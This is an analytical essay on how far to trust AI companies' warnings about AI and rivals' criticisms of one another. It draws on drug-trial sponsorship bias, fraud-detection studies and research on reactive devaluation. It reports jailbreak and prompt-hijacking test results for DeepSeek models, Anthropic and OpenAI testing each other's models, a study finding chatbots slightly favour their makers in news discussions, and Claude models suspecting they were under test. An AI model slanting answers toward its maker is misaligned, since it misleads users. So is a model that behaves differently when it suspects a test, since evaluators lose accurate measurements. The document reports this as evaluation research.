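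The accusers have interests too. Ng describes himself as strongly in favour of open source, and LeCun's former employer releases open models that, according to Townhall, stand to lose most from an approval process. Sacks chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, and the President calls the warnings a hoax. These interests make their guesses about Amodei's motives less valuable, but they don't refute the point about fixed costs, which anyone can examine without trusting them. Sacks also conceded in May 2025 that loss of control and widespread job losses were "legitimate things to worry about", and his complaint that Anthropic had hyped them beyond the evidence was about the size of the claimed harm.

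### Advertising

If warnings about AI's dangers helped sell it, we would expect most companies that sell AI to make them. Around the end of 2024, the Obsolete Newsletter reviewed public statements by the leaders of the largest technology companies and found that Musk was the only current leader to say explicitly that AI threatens human existence. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, and Jeff Bezos of Amazon thought them "overhyped". Huang compared AI to a microwave oven.

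The same newsletter retells a story from Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*. In 2014 Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting to get him to tone down his warnings, because Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world. Zuckerberg evidently saw talk of danger as bad for business, and he acted on that view in private, where he had less reason to pose.

This is good evidence against the general claim that making AI seem dangerous helps sell it, but weaker evidence about Anthropic and OpenAI. Meta, Amazon and Nvidia were already famous and earned their money from advertisements, retail, cloud services and chips, so they had little to gain from making AI seem dangerous. A young lab that needs attention and billions of dollars might gain more from it.

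The timing of warnings from those two laboratories doesn't clearly follow their need for money. Altman and Amodei both sounded more optimistic as their companies grew. Altman wrote his starkest warning in February 2015, nearly a year before OpenAI was formally founded. By November 2023, when ChatGPT was a great success, he was saying that he didn't think we would all go extinct, and the only specific downside in his September 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age* was disruption to jobs. In October 2024, Amodei published a 14,000-word essay on how well things could go.

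A commenter on The Obsolete Newsletter's article pointed out that a cynic could have acted as Altman did, talking up the danger while it attracted support and dropping the subject once safety became expensive. The newsletter's author largely agreed that this was possible, but guessed that Altman had believed what he wrote in 2015. Cynicism makes it harder to explain why Altman endorsed a slowdown in 2026, with a share sale in prospect, unless warning about the danger had become profitable again.

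The strongest evidence that AI companies time their warnings for gain comes from June 2026. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, noted that within two weeks both companies published papers about slowing down, released new flagship models and filed for IPOs. The model releases add nothing to the case. Both companies were releasing a new model roughly every four to six weeks, so a warning published on a random day would still fall within about three weeks of a release. IPO filings are much rarer, so their coinciding with the warnings is some evidence of self-interested timing.

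People with no AI product made the same warnings long before these companies existed, so the companies did not invent them as a slogan, though they could have adopted them because they were useful. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, still said in November that there was a "significant chance" of AI exterminating mankind, according to Channel 4 News' *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*. He approved of Anthropic's warnings but disagreed with its reason for carrying on despite them, which a salesman would not have done.

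### What happened after the warnings

Investors have mostly been unconcerned by the warnings. Peck (2026), in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, asked several of them in September, two days after Coxon's post. An analyst at the ratings agency S&P said that investors don't ask whether a company will end civilisation. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence thought that the danger, if anything, helped the companies, since businesses and governments would have to buy AI to defend themselves against AI. He also liked the publicity before a share sale. The investor Paul Kedrosky reported that others feared the warnings could backfire, with the White House taking a stake in the company and diluting everyone else's.

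Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November and rose 17% above the offer price, as The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026) reports. The rise doesn't show that the company's warnings helped, or even that they did no damage, because the company was growing extremely fast and nobody knows what the price would have been without them. Anthropic didn't receive the gain either, because a company sells its new shares at the offer price and the buyers keep any rise. The clearest price movement after a warning was the fall in Nvidia's shares after Amodei's essay.

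There is even less evidence on whether warnings help sales. *Economists Are Hyperventilating Over the AI Bubble* (Landymore, 2026) describes customers who capped their spending on AI tools or mixed in cheaper Chinese models because their bills had become exorbitant, and it doesn't mention fear or awe. Warnings may help most with hiring, since a researcher who is frightened of AI has a reason to join the company that appears most frightened, though that fear is also a reason to leave. Coxon had been at Anthropic for no more than four months, according to Townhall.

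The companies have so far gained less from laws than the capture account would lead one to expect. The White House accord of 29 September is voluntary, so it doesn't keep start-ups out of the market. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which clearly doesn't favor OpenAI. Townhall presents the bill as a consequence of Coxon's post, but Malone News dates its introduction to 4 September, four days before he posted. If that date is right, his post can't have prompted the bill, though the industry's earlier warnings may have.

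### Do danger labels attract people?

Serazio's argument depends on danger being attractive, and psychologists have tested a similar idea. Bushman, then at Iowa State University, describes two competing theories of warning labels. The "forbidden fruit" theory is that people want a thing more after a warning, while the "tainted fruit" theory is that they want it less because they learn from the warning that it may hurt them.

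In 1996 Bushman and Angela Stack published three experiments on warning labels for violent television films. According to Gosselt, De Jong and Van Hoof (2012), in *Effects of Media Ratings on Children and Adolescents*, the study used 360 American college students, half of them men, and one-paragraph descriptions of 12 invented films. The researchers printed the warnings in capitals between asterisks. Wren reports in *Forbidden Fruit vs. Tainted Fruit* that warnings made the violent films more interesting, especially when they came from an authority such as the US Surgeon General. The effect was strong in people who dislike being told what to do. A label advising "viewer discretion" also attracted more interest than one that only mentioned violence.

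Later research suggests the effect is smaller and less dependable. A 2003 review by Bushman and Joanne Cantor found a modest average effect size of 0.25 for males and almost none (0.003) for females. Attraction to labelled products rose from about age 8 to about 22 and then declined.

Gosselt and colleagues suspected that the earlier experiments had produced the effect by giving people very little information about the film and a conspicuous warning. They showed 657 Dutch pupils real film and game covers with normal-sized warning symbols. The pupils rated products with content warnings 5.94 out of 10 and products without them 6.08, a difference that could easily be chance. Among those aged 9 to 11, the warnings clearly reduced the appeal, from 6.45 to 6.12.

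Health warnings also mostly put people off. In *Effect of health warning labels on motivation towards energy-dense snack foods*, labels reduced people's motivation for snacks in two experiments. In *Warning labels on alcoholic beverage containers*, a pilot trial among young Mexican adults, those who saw a yellow warning were 44% less likely to call a beer attractive, although neither the yellow nor the red label had a clear effect on whether people would buy it. *Evaluating source credibility effects in health labelling using vending machines* reports an exception at a hospital, where a health label from a highly credible source increased sales, but only at the machine in the emergency department and only for card payments.

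All of this is a loose analogy for AI, because the Surgeon General wasn't selling the films and a student choosing what to watch is not much like a company choosing software. A closer precedent may be the finding, which Olson traces back to the 1940s, that an argument persuades better when the speaker admits its weaknesses. But admitting that a product has some drawbacks is very different from warning customers that it might kill them.

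The comparison between films and beer is still useful. Some viewers want the violence in a violent film, but nobody drinks beer to get liver disease. Warnings about AI can likewise describe something customers want or something they don't. When a company says that its model is dangerously good at finding software flaws, as Anthropic did with Mythos, the danger is the ability that a customer would pay for. When Amodei says that swarms of agents attack computers nobody asked them to attack, he is describing a defect. Mark Malek, an investment chief whom Peck interviewed, worried much more about operational and security failures than about the end of humanity, and an agent that disobeys its owner is a security failure. Advertising therefore explains warnings about capability much better than warnings about loss of control.

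### A motive or a by-product?

A company's warning can have a lower likelihood ratio if the company gave it because it expected to gain, but not merely because the company did gain. According to Malone News, Chicago's large meatpackers had supported federal inspection since 1891 because it reopened European markets to American meat, and inspection later burdened their smaller competitors. The large packers plainly gained from inspection, but that did not mean the meat was clean.

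Serazio's "intentional or not" covers both deliberate and accidental advertising, which makes his claim easier to defend but less useful for judging a warning. If the advertising is accidental, the ratio does not change. Townhall similarly points out that people who own shares in Anthropic also fund groups that campaign for AI safety. Investors who secretly wanted regulation as a barrier to competitors would do that, but so would investors who were already worried about AI and put money into both a company and a movement that shared their worry.

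Ng describes how an accidental benefit of warning about AI can become a cause of further warnings. Someone makes a mild statement about danger, gets attention and praise, and makes a stronger one next time. Nobody has to lie or plan anything, but the later statements depend less on the facts than the first one did. Ng adds that any particular person's motives are hard to guess, and he prefers to argue about policies.

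How much to discount a company's warning depends on how often marketing leads the company to warn when it would otherwise have kept quiet. The neutral source in the earlier example warned about 80% of real dangers and 10% of unreal ones, a ratio of 8. If marketing made that source speak in one in ten of the cases where it would have kept quiet, it would warn about 82% of real dangers and 19% of unreal ones. The ratio would fall to 4.3, and a listener who first thought the danger 10% likely to be real should move to 32% instead of 47%. If marketing made the source speak in one in four of those cases, the ratio would be 2.6 and the listener would end at 23%. The ratio would reach 1 only if marketing made the source speak in all of them, and a company like that would not have softened its tone as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2024.

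These rates are guesses, but the evidence gives some idea of which to use. The risk factors in a share filing deserve almost no weight, because companies list them largely to protect themselves from investors' lawsuits and would do so almost regardless of the actual risk. Carpenter (2026), in *AI's exciting investment opportunity*, notes that the risk factors in Anthropic's October filing run from page 26 to page 120. For a warning that a product on sale is alarmingly capable, one in four seems reasonable until an outsider has checked the capability. For a warning that the company may lose control of its own systems, one in ten seems closer, because the warning draws attention to a defect and could lead to a ban. That rate leaves about half of the original ratio.

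## How accurate are rivals when they report each other's faults?

A company that reports a fault in a competitor's product gains if people believe the report. Medicine has the best evidence on how much this incentive distorts companies' claims, because drug makers often pay for trials comparing their own drug with a competitor's.

### Drug trials

Heres and colleagues (2006), in *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, collected 42 reports of trials that compared newer antipsychotics (drugs for schizophrenia) with one another, 33 of them funded by drug companies. The researchers hid the drugs' names and doses in the abstracts of the funded trials and asked two doctors who didn't know the sponsor which drug came out ahead. They picked the sponsor's drug in 27 of the 30 abstracts they rated. Trials of the same two drugs could therefore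 reach opposite conclusions depending on who had paid. The results were about the same for peer-reviewed abstracts, with the sponsor's drug ahead in 19 of 21.

A favourable result from a sponsor like this is weak evidence that its drug is better. Suppose the sponsor's drug is better in half of these trials. For 90% of all the trials to favour it, at least 80% of the other half must have favoured it wrongly. The likelihood ratio is then at most 1.25, so a favourable result raises a reader's confidence that the drug is better from 50% to at most about 56%. An unfavourable result, like any statement against interest, is much stronger evidence. Companies can choose comparisons they expect to win, so the sponsor's drug may be better in more than half of the trials. In that case, much of the evidence comes from the company's decision to run the trial, and a favourable result adds little.

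Most of the problems Heres and colleagues found were subtle choices about how to run and report a trial. They did not accuse the sponsors of inventing data or wilfully misleading readers. The choice of dose is the clearest example. Risperidone works best at about 4 to 8 mg a day, and higher doses cause more movement disorders without working any better. Its manufacturer's trials used 2 to 6 mg, while competitors consistently used more, and some allowed up to 12 mg. A competitor could then truthfully report that its patients on risperidone had developed movement disorders, although fewer would have done so on a normal dose. Several trials also capped olanzapine at 15 mg a day, below its most effective dose of 20 mg.

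Sponsors could also bias a trial through the choice of patients. Risperidone had been on sale for more than five years when several newer drugs were compared with it, so some patients might already have tried it without success, and reports seldom said whether the trial had excluded them. Reports often described results that favored the sponsor's drug in detail, but gave unfavorable ones a sentence at the end or left them out. Some companies presented one trial at several conferences under different first authors, which made it look like several trials.

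Heres and colleagues call this part of their analysis speculative, because only rerunning a trial without the suspect choice could prove that the choice changed the result. They also note that company trials often had better methods than independent ones, whose groups ranged from 9 to 113 patients. A reader who ignored all company-funded trials would lose much of the best data.

The pattern extends beyond psychiatry. Flacco and colleagues (2015), in *Head-to-head randomized trials are mostly industry sponsored*, analysed 319 trials published in 2011 that compared drugs, biological treatments or medical devices directly. The odds of a result favourable to the experimental treatment were 2.8 times as high in company-funded trials as in independent ones. If half of the independent trials were favourable, for example, about 74% of the company-funded trials would be.

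Companies succeeded most often, in 55 of 57 cases, in trials designed to show that a treatment is no worse than another by more than a set margin. The result depends heavily on the margin, and Heres and colleagues criticised trials that would have declared two drugs equivalent if one had just over 60% of the other's effect. Trials that set two companies against each other could avoid some of these problems, but they are very rare. Of the 182 company-funded trials that Flacco and colleagues analysed, 23 had two company sponsors and only three were what they call "truly antagonistic" comparisons.

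### Who finds fraud

Rivals also have a motive to look for faults that nobody else is looking for, and sometimes the skill to find them. If they report enough real faults, their reports can be useful despite the bias.

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) traced who first exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, the media and industry regulators 13% each, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices the stock market, 7%. Clients and competitors together exposed only 5%, or about 11 cases, according to the breakdown in Business Ethics' *Who Detects Corporate Fraud?* (2010).

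That is fewer than their motive would suggest. Some competitors may have tipped off a journalist or regulator who then got the credit, but the main reason is probably that competitors lack inside information. Dyck and colleagues point out that employees come across fraud in their normal work, while outsiders have to look for it. They estimate that inside information makes an actor 15 percentage points more likely to detect a fraud, although the effect disappears when they give the biggest cases more weight.

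AI companies have the same problem with each other, so we should expect a rival's report to be better informed about how a released model behaves than about what happens inside the company that made it. For example, Suleyman's warning about what Anthropic's training will lead to is less well informed than a test of Claude would be.

Dyck and colleagues also found that the prospect of gain can bring out true reports. In the US, people who expose fraud against the government can collect 15 to 30% of the money recovered. Such fraud is more common in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the healthcare frauds and 14% of those in other industries. However, the researchers excluded cases that courts dismissed or that settled for small sums, so we can't tell from their data whether rewards also attract more false accusations, which would affect the likelihood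 ratio too.

Research on short sellers does include accusations that were never confirmed. These investors borrow shares, sell them, and profit if the price falls before they buy them back, so they gain by publishing bad news about a company. Business Ethics reports that they exposed 15% of the frauds. Appel and Fos (2023), in *Short Campaigns by Hedge Funds*, studied 323 campaigns in which 53 hedge funds publicly attacked a company between 1996 and 2019. Later events, such as a regulator's fine, confirmed the allegations in 34% of them. Appel and Fos also cite a study of a wider range of short sellers, which found that about 30% of their fraud allegations proved right.

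A success rate of one in three may be much better than picking companies at random would achieve. If 5% of similar companies (an invented figure) had a comparable fault that came to light, a campaign would have raised the probability from 5% to 34%, a likelihood ratio of about 10. The real ratio could be higher, since some unconfirmed allegations were presumably true. It could also be lower, because a public attack may prompt the investigation that confirms it, while the same fault at another company goes unnoticed.

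Some short sellers' reports deserve more belief than others. Appel and Fos found a strong correlation between how verifiable an allegation was and whether it was later confirmed. The hedge funds they studied all published under their own names, and the targets' share prices did not recover in the following months, which they take as evidence against manipulation. Pseudonymous reports look less trustworthy. Financial Advisor's *Hedge Funds Ensnared in Expansive DOJ Probe Into Short Selling* describes research by the law professor Joshua Mitts, who linked more than 1,700 such reports to over $20 billion of temporary mispricing. The reports could set off a brief panic that let the short seller cash out before the shares rebounded.

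Like the hedge funds, an AI company that publicly criticises a competitor puts its name to the criticism. But it may lose nothing if it is wrong, whereas a short seller who is wrong for long enough loses money.

### The American government tests DeepSeek

Governments are rivals too. On 30 September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published tests of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It compared them with four American models, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises the results:

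- The best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the gap was largest.
- One American model was 35% cheaper on average than DeepSeek's best model for a similar level of performance.
- Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to obey malicious instructions that an attacker had planted.
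- The same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests that used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards. The American models complied with 8%.
- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives.

The announcement was openly partisan. Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, called it an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". President Trump's AI Action Plan had told CAISI to evaluate Chinese models. Hartford, who supports open models, called the report industrial policy in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* and argued that it exists because DeepSeek threatened American companies' market share. That is a fair reading of Lutnick's statement, but it doesn't show whether the 94% figure is correct.

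The risperidone trials suggest that one place to look for a skew is the test's set-up. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on its own machines instead of using DeepSeek's online service. A service can add safeguards that the bare model lacks, so the test is a good guide for someone who downloads the model and a less certain one for someone who uses the service. Still, the gap between 94% and 8% is so large that the set-up probably doesn't account for all of it.

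The choice of headline also matters. "Four times as many" sounds alarming, but NIST's summary doesn't give the underlying rates, and a difference between 1% and 4% would matter much less than one between 20% and 80%. In a later test with more questions, CAISI found that one of the three DeepSeek models, R1-0528, went along with about 26% of the party's talking points when asked in Chinese. The two tests' scores are not directly comparable, but the later result suggests that the problem was not tiny.

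A sceptic can download the same DeepSeek models and try the same public jailbreaks, but CAISI's private benchmarks are harder to check.

CAISI's later reports are a better test of whether its findings follow the facts. CAISI (2026) found that a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was cheaper to use than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) described that Chinese model as probably the most capable with downloadable weights at its release, and reported that none of the publicly available hijacking attacks had worked on it. An agency that only wanted to discredit Chinese models would have had little reason to publish either result. The July report also uses much calmer language and, on general capability, presents the developer's claims alongside CAISI's measurements.

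The V4 Pro report shows how much the results depend on who picks the tests. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose for its own technical report, V4 Pro looked about as capable as American models that were two months old, but on CAISI's benchmarks it was about eight months behind. It scored 90% on a public test of graduate-level science questions, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On PortBench, a software test that CAISI built and keeps private, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%.

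There are reasons to prefer CAISI's selection. It committed to its set of benchmarks in advance, so it could not drop the ones that DeepSeek did well on, and a developer can't train its model on a private test it has never seen. But outsiders can't examine a private test either, so they must trust CAISI that it is fair.

Heres and colleagues suggested that a company running a trial should ask its competitor what dose to use. CAISI did something similar when it tested GLM-5.2. It used the settings that the developer, Z.ai, recommends, and a special prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics tests. Without that prompt, the scores were 5 to 10% lower. CAISI also reproduced two of Z.ai's published results to check that it was running the model properly.

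### Anthropic and OpenAI test each other

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their in-house safety tests on each other's public models, and both published the results on 27 August. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) reported Anthropic's results in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. They judged OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to be as well aligned overall as Anthropic's own models, or better. They were more critical of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which helped simulated users with requests such as planning terrorist attacks on sporting events. A simple, direct request was enough in most of these cases.

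The summary was more favorable to o4-mini than some of the detailed findings were. A later passage groups o4-mini with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 as worse than Anthropic's models on many measures, including cooperation with misuse. If Anthropic had mainly wanted to make a competitor look bad, it would have put that passage at the top.

OpenAI (2025) found that Anthropic's Claude models were the best of those tested at keeping to their original instructions when a user tried to override them, but less resistant to jailbreaks than o3 and o4-mini. In tests of whether models make up facts, Claude refused to answer up to 70% of the time. OpenAI also found mistakes by its automatic grader in one jailbreak test, and reported that Claude did as well as o3 after OpenAI allowed for them. A drug company like those Heres and colleagues studied might have left out that correction.

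Both companies used tests they had designed themselves, which could make the competitor look worse or better. Anthropic ran OpenAI's models in software it had built for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in using tools in about 6% of the conversations. This resembles giving a competitor's drug at the wrong dose, except that Anthropic disclosed the problem and warned that it made the more complex results harder to interpret. Anthropic had also designed some of its scenarios around Claude's known faults, and OpenAI's test of conflicting instructions consisted of prompts that people had found by attacking OpenAI's models. Tests like these tend to make the competitor look better, since its weaknesses may be different. Claude's win on conflicting instructions should therefore count for less than it appears to.

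The testers chose the tests both in this exercise and in CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek, so that can't explain why the first sounds collegial and the second sounds like a press release about an enemy. Reciprocity probably explains more. CAISI's evaluation went only one way, whereas here each company knew the other was about to publish a report on its models, and they exchanged results beforehand to avoid misunderstandings. If one company had exaggerated, the people who knew the model best would have corrected it, and the other company might have exaggerated in return.

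OpenAI and Anthropic also drew narrower conclusions than Lutnick did. OpenAI warned readers against making sweeping claims based on its results, and Anthropic said it was not aiming for precise comparisons. Lutnick generalized from three models by one company to the danger of relying on foreign AI.

Reciprocity also gives both sides a reason to go easy on each other. OpenAI and Anthropic both benefit if the public thinks that leading models are reasonably safe, and Anthropic's finding that no model from either company was "egregiously misaligned" suits them equally. The test also did OpenAI less harm than it might have, because by August it had released GPT-5 and could answer criticism of the older models by pointing to the new one. So Anthropic's praise of o3 is a statement against interest, but one that did Anthropic fairly little harm. Still, the criticisms are detailed, with long extracts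 from the conversations, so the two companies can't have been going very easy on each other.

We would trust this exercise more than the 2025 report on DeepSeek to show how the tested models compare, mainly because the tested party could object before publication. The reservations about CAISI's motives matter much less for the largest differences it found, such as the jailbreak result, than for the report's tone.

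### Chatbots and their makers

People also ask chatbots whom to believe, and the company that made the chatbot is often a party to the dispute. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested whether AI models go easy on their makers. They collected 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies and asked 21 models from the same companies to discuss them, using 25 prompts. Other AI models then scored how favourable each answer was. The researchers registered their hypotheses and methods before the test, so they could not choose the analysis afterwards to suit the result.

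To measure partiality, they estimated how much more favourably a company's models treated stories about that company than you would expect from how harsh each story was and how generous each model was in general. A score of 1 would mean that a model was always as favourable as possible to its maker and as unfavourable as possible to everyone else, and 0 would mean no partiality. Models from Musk's company xAI scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04. Finke and Casper found no evidence of partiality in models from Google, Meta or Alibaba.

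These effects are too small for a user to notice in a single conversation, but everyone who asks gets the same slight tilt. One of the more extreme answers came from a DeepSeek model asked whether DeepSeek needed more regulation after OpenAI accused it of improperly harvesting data. The model dismissed the accusation as an unsubstantiated claim by a direct competitor and added: "Regulation should follow evidence, not competitive panic." Here a product of the accused company discounted the accusation because of the accuser's interest. The point about OpenAI's motive is reasonable, but the fact that a chatbot made it should add no weight.

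Finke and Casper also found no sign that the scoring models favoured their own makers. They think this is because they never told these models which company's system had written an answer. This result gives some reassurance about Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models, in which Claude did the grading and could rarely see which model it was grading.

The study doesn't establish what causes the partiality. Companies might train it in deliberately, or it might come from training on text by their own employees. A model might also have learned the aim of protecting its maker without anyone intending it. Anthropic's published guidelines for Claude ask it to be even-handed, but also to be quite cautious about causing Anthropic reputational harm, and these could conflict when the news about Anthropic is bad.

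At all four companies whose models showed a clear effect, the newest model was the least biased. Newer models may really be less biased, or they may be better at recognising a test. In at least 23 answers, two Claude models suggested that they might be in a test. One of these answers suggested that the test was whether the model would accept fabricated documents that made Anthropic look bad. Finke and Casper advise journalists and researchers working on politically sensitive topics to use AI systems from more than one company, or none. Someone who wants to know about Amodei's warnings could ask both Claude and a Google or Meta model, and look most closely at the points where they disagree.

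## Do people discount rivals more than they should?

Rivals' reports are often skewed, so listeners should discount them somewhat. Psychologists have studied whether people discount them too much, mostly by testing how people judge proposals in political conflicts. In 1988 Lee Ross and Constance Stillinger of Stanford University proposed the term "reactive devaluation" for rating a proposal or claim lower because an opponent made it.

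### Arms cuts and peace plans

Ross and Stillinger's *Barriers to Conflict Resolution* (1991) describes an early experiment in which researchers asked American pedestrians about a plan for drastic cuts to both American and Soviet nuclear weapons. Of those told that the plan came from President Ronald Reagan, 90% thought it favoured the US or was even-handed. The share was 80% when the researchers credited the plan to unnamed policy analysts and 44% when they credited it to the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev.

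The drop from 80% to 44% could be sound reasoning, even though it looks like prejudice. Suppose a pedestrian thinks there is an 80% chance that a plan like this is fair to the US, and then learns that it is Gorbachev's. To end at 44%, the pedestrian has to believe that Gorbachev would be about five times as likely to propose the plan if it was bad for the US as if it was fair. It isn't absurd to be that suspicious of a Soviet leader in the 1980s.

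In another early study, the opponent was much milder. Stanford students rated several plans for the university to sell its investments linked to apartheid South Africa. They liked the plan it eventually adopted less after the university announced it than when it was hypothetical. The students already knew what the plan contained, so they mainly learned from the announcement that the university was willing to do this much. That might be a reason to hold out for more, but hardly a reason to think the plan itself worse.

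Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002), in *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*, tested the effect in a live conflict. In their first study, Israeli Jews rated a real peace plan written by Israelis less favourably when the researchers attributed it to the Palestinians than when they attributed it to the Israeli government. The false label would also have misled someone who was reasoning perfectly well.

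In the second study, both Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs rated a Palestinian plan lower when they thought it came from the other side. The Israeli government of the time was dovish, meaning that it favoured compromise. Arabs and Jewish "hawks" thought a proposal attributed to that government was relatively bad for their own people and good for their adversaries, but Jewish "doves" did not. The hawks' suspicion of their own country's government suggests that people can also discount proposals from political opponents at home.

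The third study examined whether people interpret the same terms differently depending on who wrote them. This could easily happen with proposals about AI. When Amodei calls for "outside evaluators", a listener who trusts him may picture METR's staff with full access, while one who doesn't may picture a friendly consultancy that sees only what the company shows it. They would then disagree about what he had proposed, and a more detailed proposal might settle it.

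### Inference or bias?

An opponent's support for a proposal is evidence about its contents, so it can be rational to value the proposal less because of that support. Malhotra and Ginges (2010), in *Preferring balanced vs. advantageous peace agreements*, accept that this is reasonable when the proposal's value is uncertain. They also quote Floyd Spence, a US congressman, on an arms treaty with the Soviet Union. Spence reasoned, plausibly, that the Russians would only accept a treaty that was in their interests, and then concluded that "if it is in their best interests, it cannot be in our best interest." That conclusion follows only if every gain for one side is a loss for the other, but a treaty that makes an accidental nuclear war less likely benefits both.

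An AI slowdown that helps China or a competing company might also make Americans safer, depending on its terms.

One way an experiment can separate inference from bias is to give people everything they need to judge a proposal themselves, so that knowing who wrote it adds no information. If they still rate it lower because of who wrote it, that is bias. Malhotra and Ginges read the earlier research as showing that negotiators devalue offers even when the terms are nearly unambiguous, and even when the other party isn't an opponent. But if the terms are even slightly ambiguous, some of the devaluation could still be inference, particularly if people interpret the same words differently.

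Another test is to vary how much people trust the opponent. If people are making an inference, they should discount a distrusted opponent more heavily than a fairly trusted one. Millard and Porter (2018), in *Testing the Hard Case*, examined this using the Iranian nuclear deal, which their respondents did not see as a great threat. Respondents still devalued terms from the antagonist. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, neither trust in the antagonist nor the level of threat significantly changed the size of that effect. This counts somewhat against the inference account, but the null result is fairly weak evidence because an experiment needs many more people to detect a change in the size of an effect than to detect the effect itself.

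Malhotra and Ginges tried a third approach, varying who supported the plan rather than who wrote it. In 2006 a survey company telephoned 450 Israelis about the Geneva Accords, an unofficial Israeli-Palestinian agreement on a two-state solution. The interviewers asked them to imagine that recent polls had found a majority of Israelis, and a majority of Palestinians, for or against the accords, or gave them no such information. The table shows how many in each group said they would vote for the accords.

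| | Most Palestinians support | No information on Palestinians | Most Palestinians oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most Israelis support | 59% | 58% | 54% |
| No information on Israelis | 49% | 55% | 49% |
| Most Israelis oppose | 36% | 30% | 52% |

By Spence's logic, support should rise from left to right in every row, but it doesn't. Averaged over the rows, 48% would vote for the accords when most Palestinians supported them and 52% when most opposed them, a difference that could easily be chance. What other Israelis thought mattered much more. The imaginary polls changed people's beliefs about Palestinian opinion only from 3.0 to 3.5 on a seven-point scale, but the polls of Israelis changed beliefs by the same amount and still affected votes.

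Malhotra and Ginges think people prefer balanced deals because both sides are more likely to carry them out. Participants rated the accords as easier to implement when the two peoples' views matched, and 55% would vote for them, compared with 46% when the views differed. The oddest result, that 52% would support a plan everybody else opposed, also fits this explanation, although each group had only about 50 people.

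*The effect of news coverage* is evidence for the opposite conclusion. In that experiment, a news report that the opponent had accepted or rejected an Israeli concession changed how Israeli Jews evaluated it. An opponent's support seems to lower a plan's appeal in some settings but not in others. Spence missed an advantage of such support. If China endorsed limits on AI development, that would be some evidence that the limits suited China, but also some evidence that China would keep to them.

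These experiments are about proposals, which correspond to the request in a warning. They say less about reported facts and forecasts.

### A game with right answers

Political experiments have no correct answers to check against, so nobody can say exactly how much the participants should have trusted the other side. *Confidence signalling aids deception in strategic interactions* (Pulford, Mangiarulo and Colman, 2025) reports an experiment that does have correct answers. Pairs of students had to decide which of two shapes was closer in size to a target. In each trial, one player saw a target that clearly matched one of the shapes, while the other saw a target midway between them. The players knew only that their information might differ in quality. They talked for up to two minutes, then wrote their answers separately.

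The payoffs gave the better-informed player a reason to lie. If both players were right, each stood to win £30, and if both were wrong, £20. If only one was right, that player stood to win £60 and the other £10 or nothing. (A lottery picked two participants to be paid for real.)

The informed player opened with the right answer on 63% of trials, opened with a lie on 6%, and held back at first on the other 31%. The partner still wrote down the wrong answer after about a fifth of the honest openings, or 13% of all trials.

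A partner who follows an honest suggestion wins £30 instead of £10 or nothing, and one who rejects a lie gains exactly as much. Partners should therefore reject a suggestion only if it is more likely to be a lie than the truth. When informed players spoke first, they made about ten honest suggestions for every lie, so their partners should have followed every suggestion and would have been right about 91% of the time. Rejecting a fifth at random would have reduced that to about 75%.

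The rejections seem to have been close to random. Players chose the right answer despite a lie 19% of the time when the liar stuck to it, and rejected the truth 20% of the time. The first figure is rough because there were fewer than 50 such lies, but there is no sign that players were more suspicious of liars than of honest partners. They trusted honest partners too little and dishonest ones too much.

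Some of these rejections may not have come from distrust. On average, players rated the chance that they had been deceived as low, and some may have preferred their own guess. They also couldn't be sure that their partner knew more than they did. Pulford and colleagues suggest that reactance, a tendency to treat attempts at persuasion as a threat to one's freedom, may explain the self-defeating choices, but they didn't measure it. The players got no feedback on their answers, so they couldn't learn whom to believe. People who hear forecasts about AI have a similar problem, since they may wait years to find out who was right.

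### Overestimating self-interest

Listeners may also discount rivals too much because they overestimate how much self-interest affects what people do. Dale Miller and Rebecca Ratner (1998), in *The Disparity Between the Actual and Assumed Power of Self-Interest*, found that people overestimated how much a payment would increase others' willingness to give blood, and how closely others' opinions on a policy followed their personal stake in it.

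Justin Kruger and Thomas Gilovich (1999) called a related tendency naive cynicism. They asked people, including married couples, to divide responsibility for good and bad outcomes and to predict how others would divide it. People expected others to claim credit and avoid blame more than they actually did.

An error like this makes a listener overestimate a warner's false-alarm rate. In the earlier example, a warning from a company that occasionally speaks up for marketing reasons raised the listener's estimate of the probability that the danger was real from 10% to 32%. A cynic who thought the company warned about 40% of unreal dangers would raise it only to about 19%.

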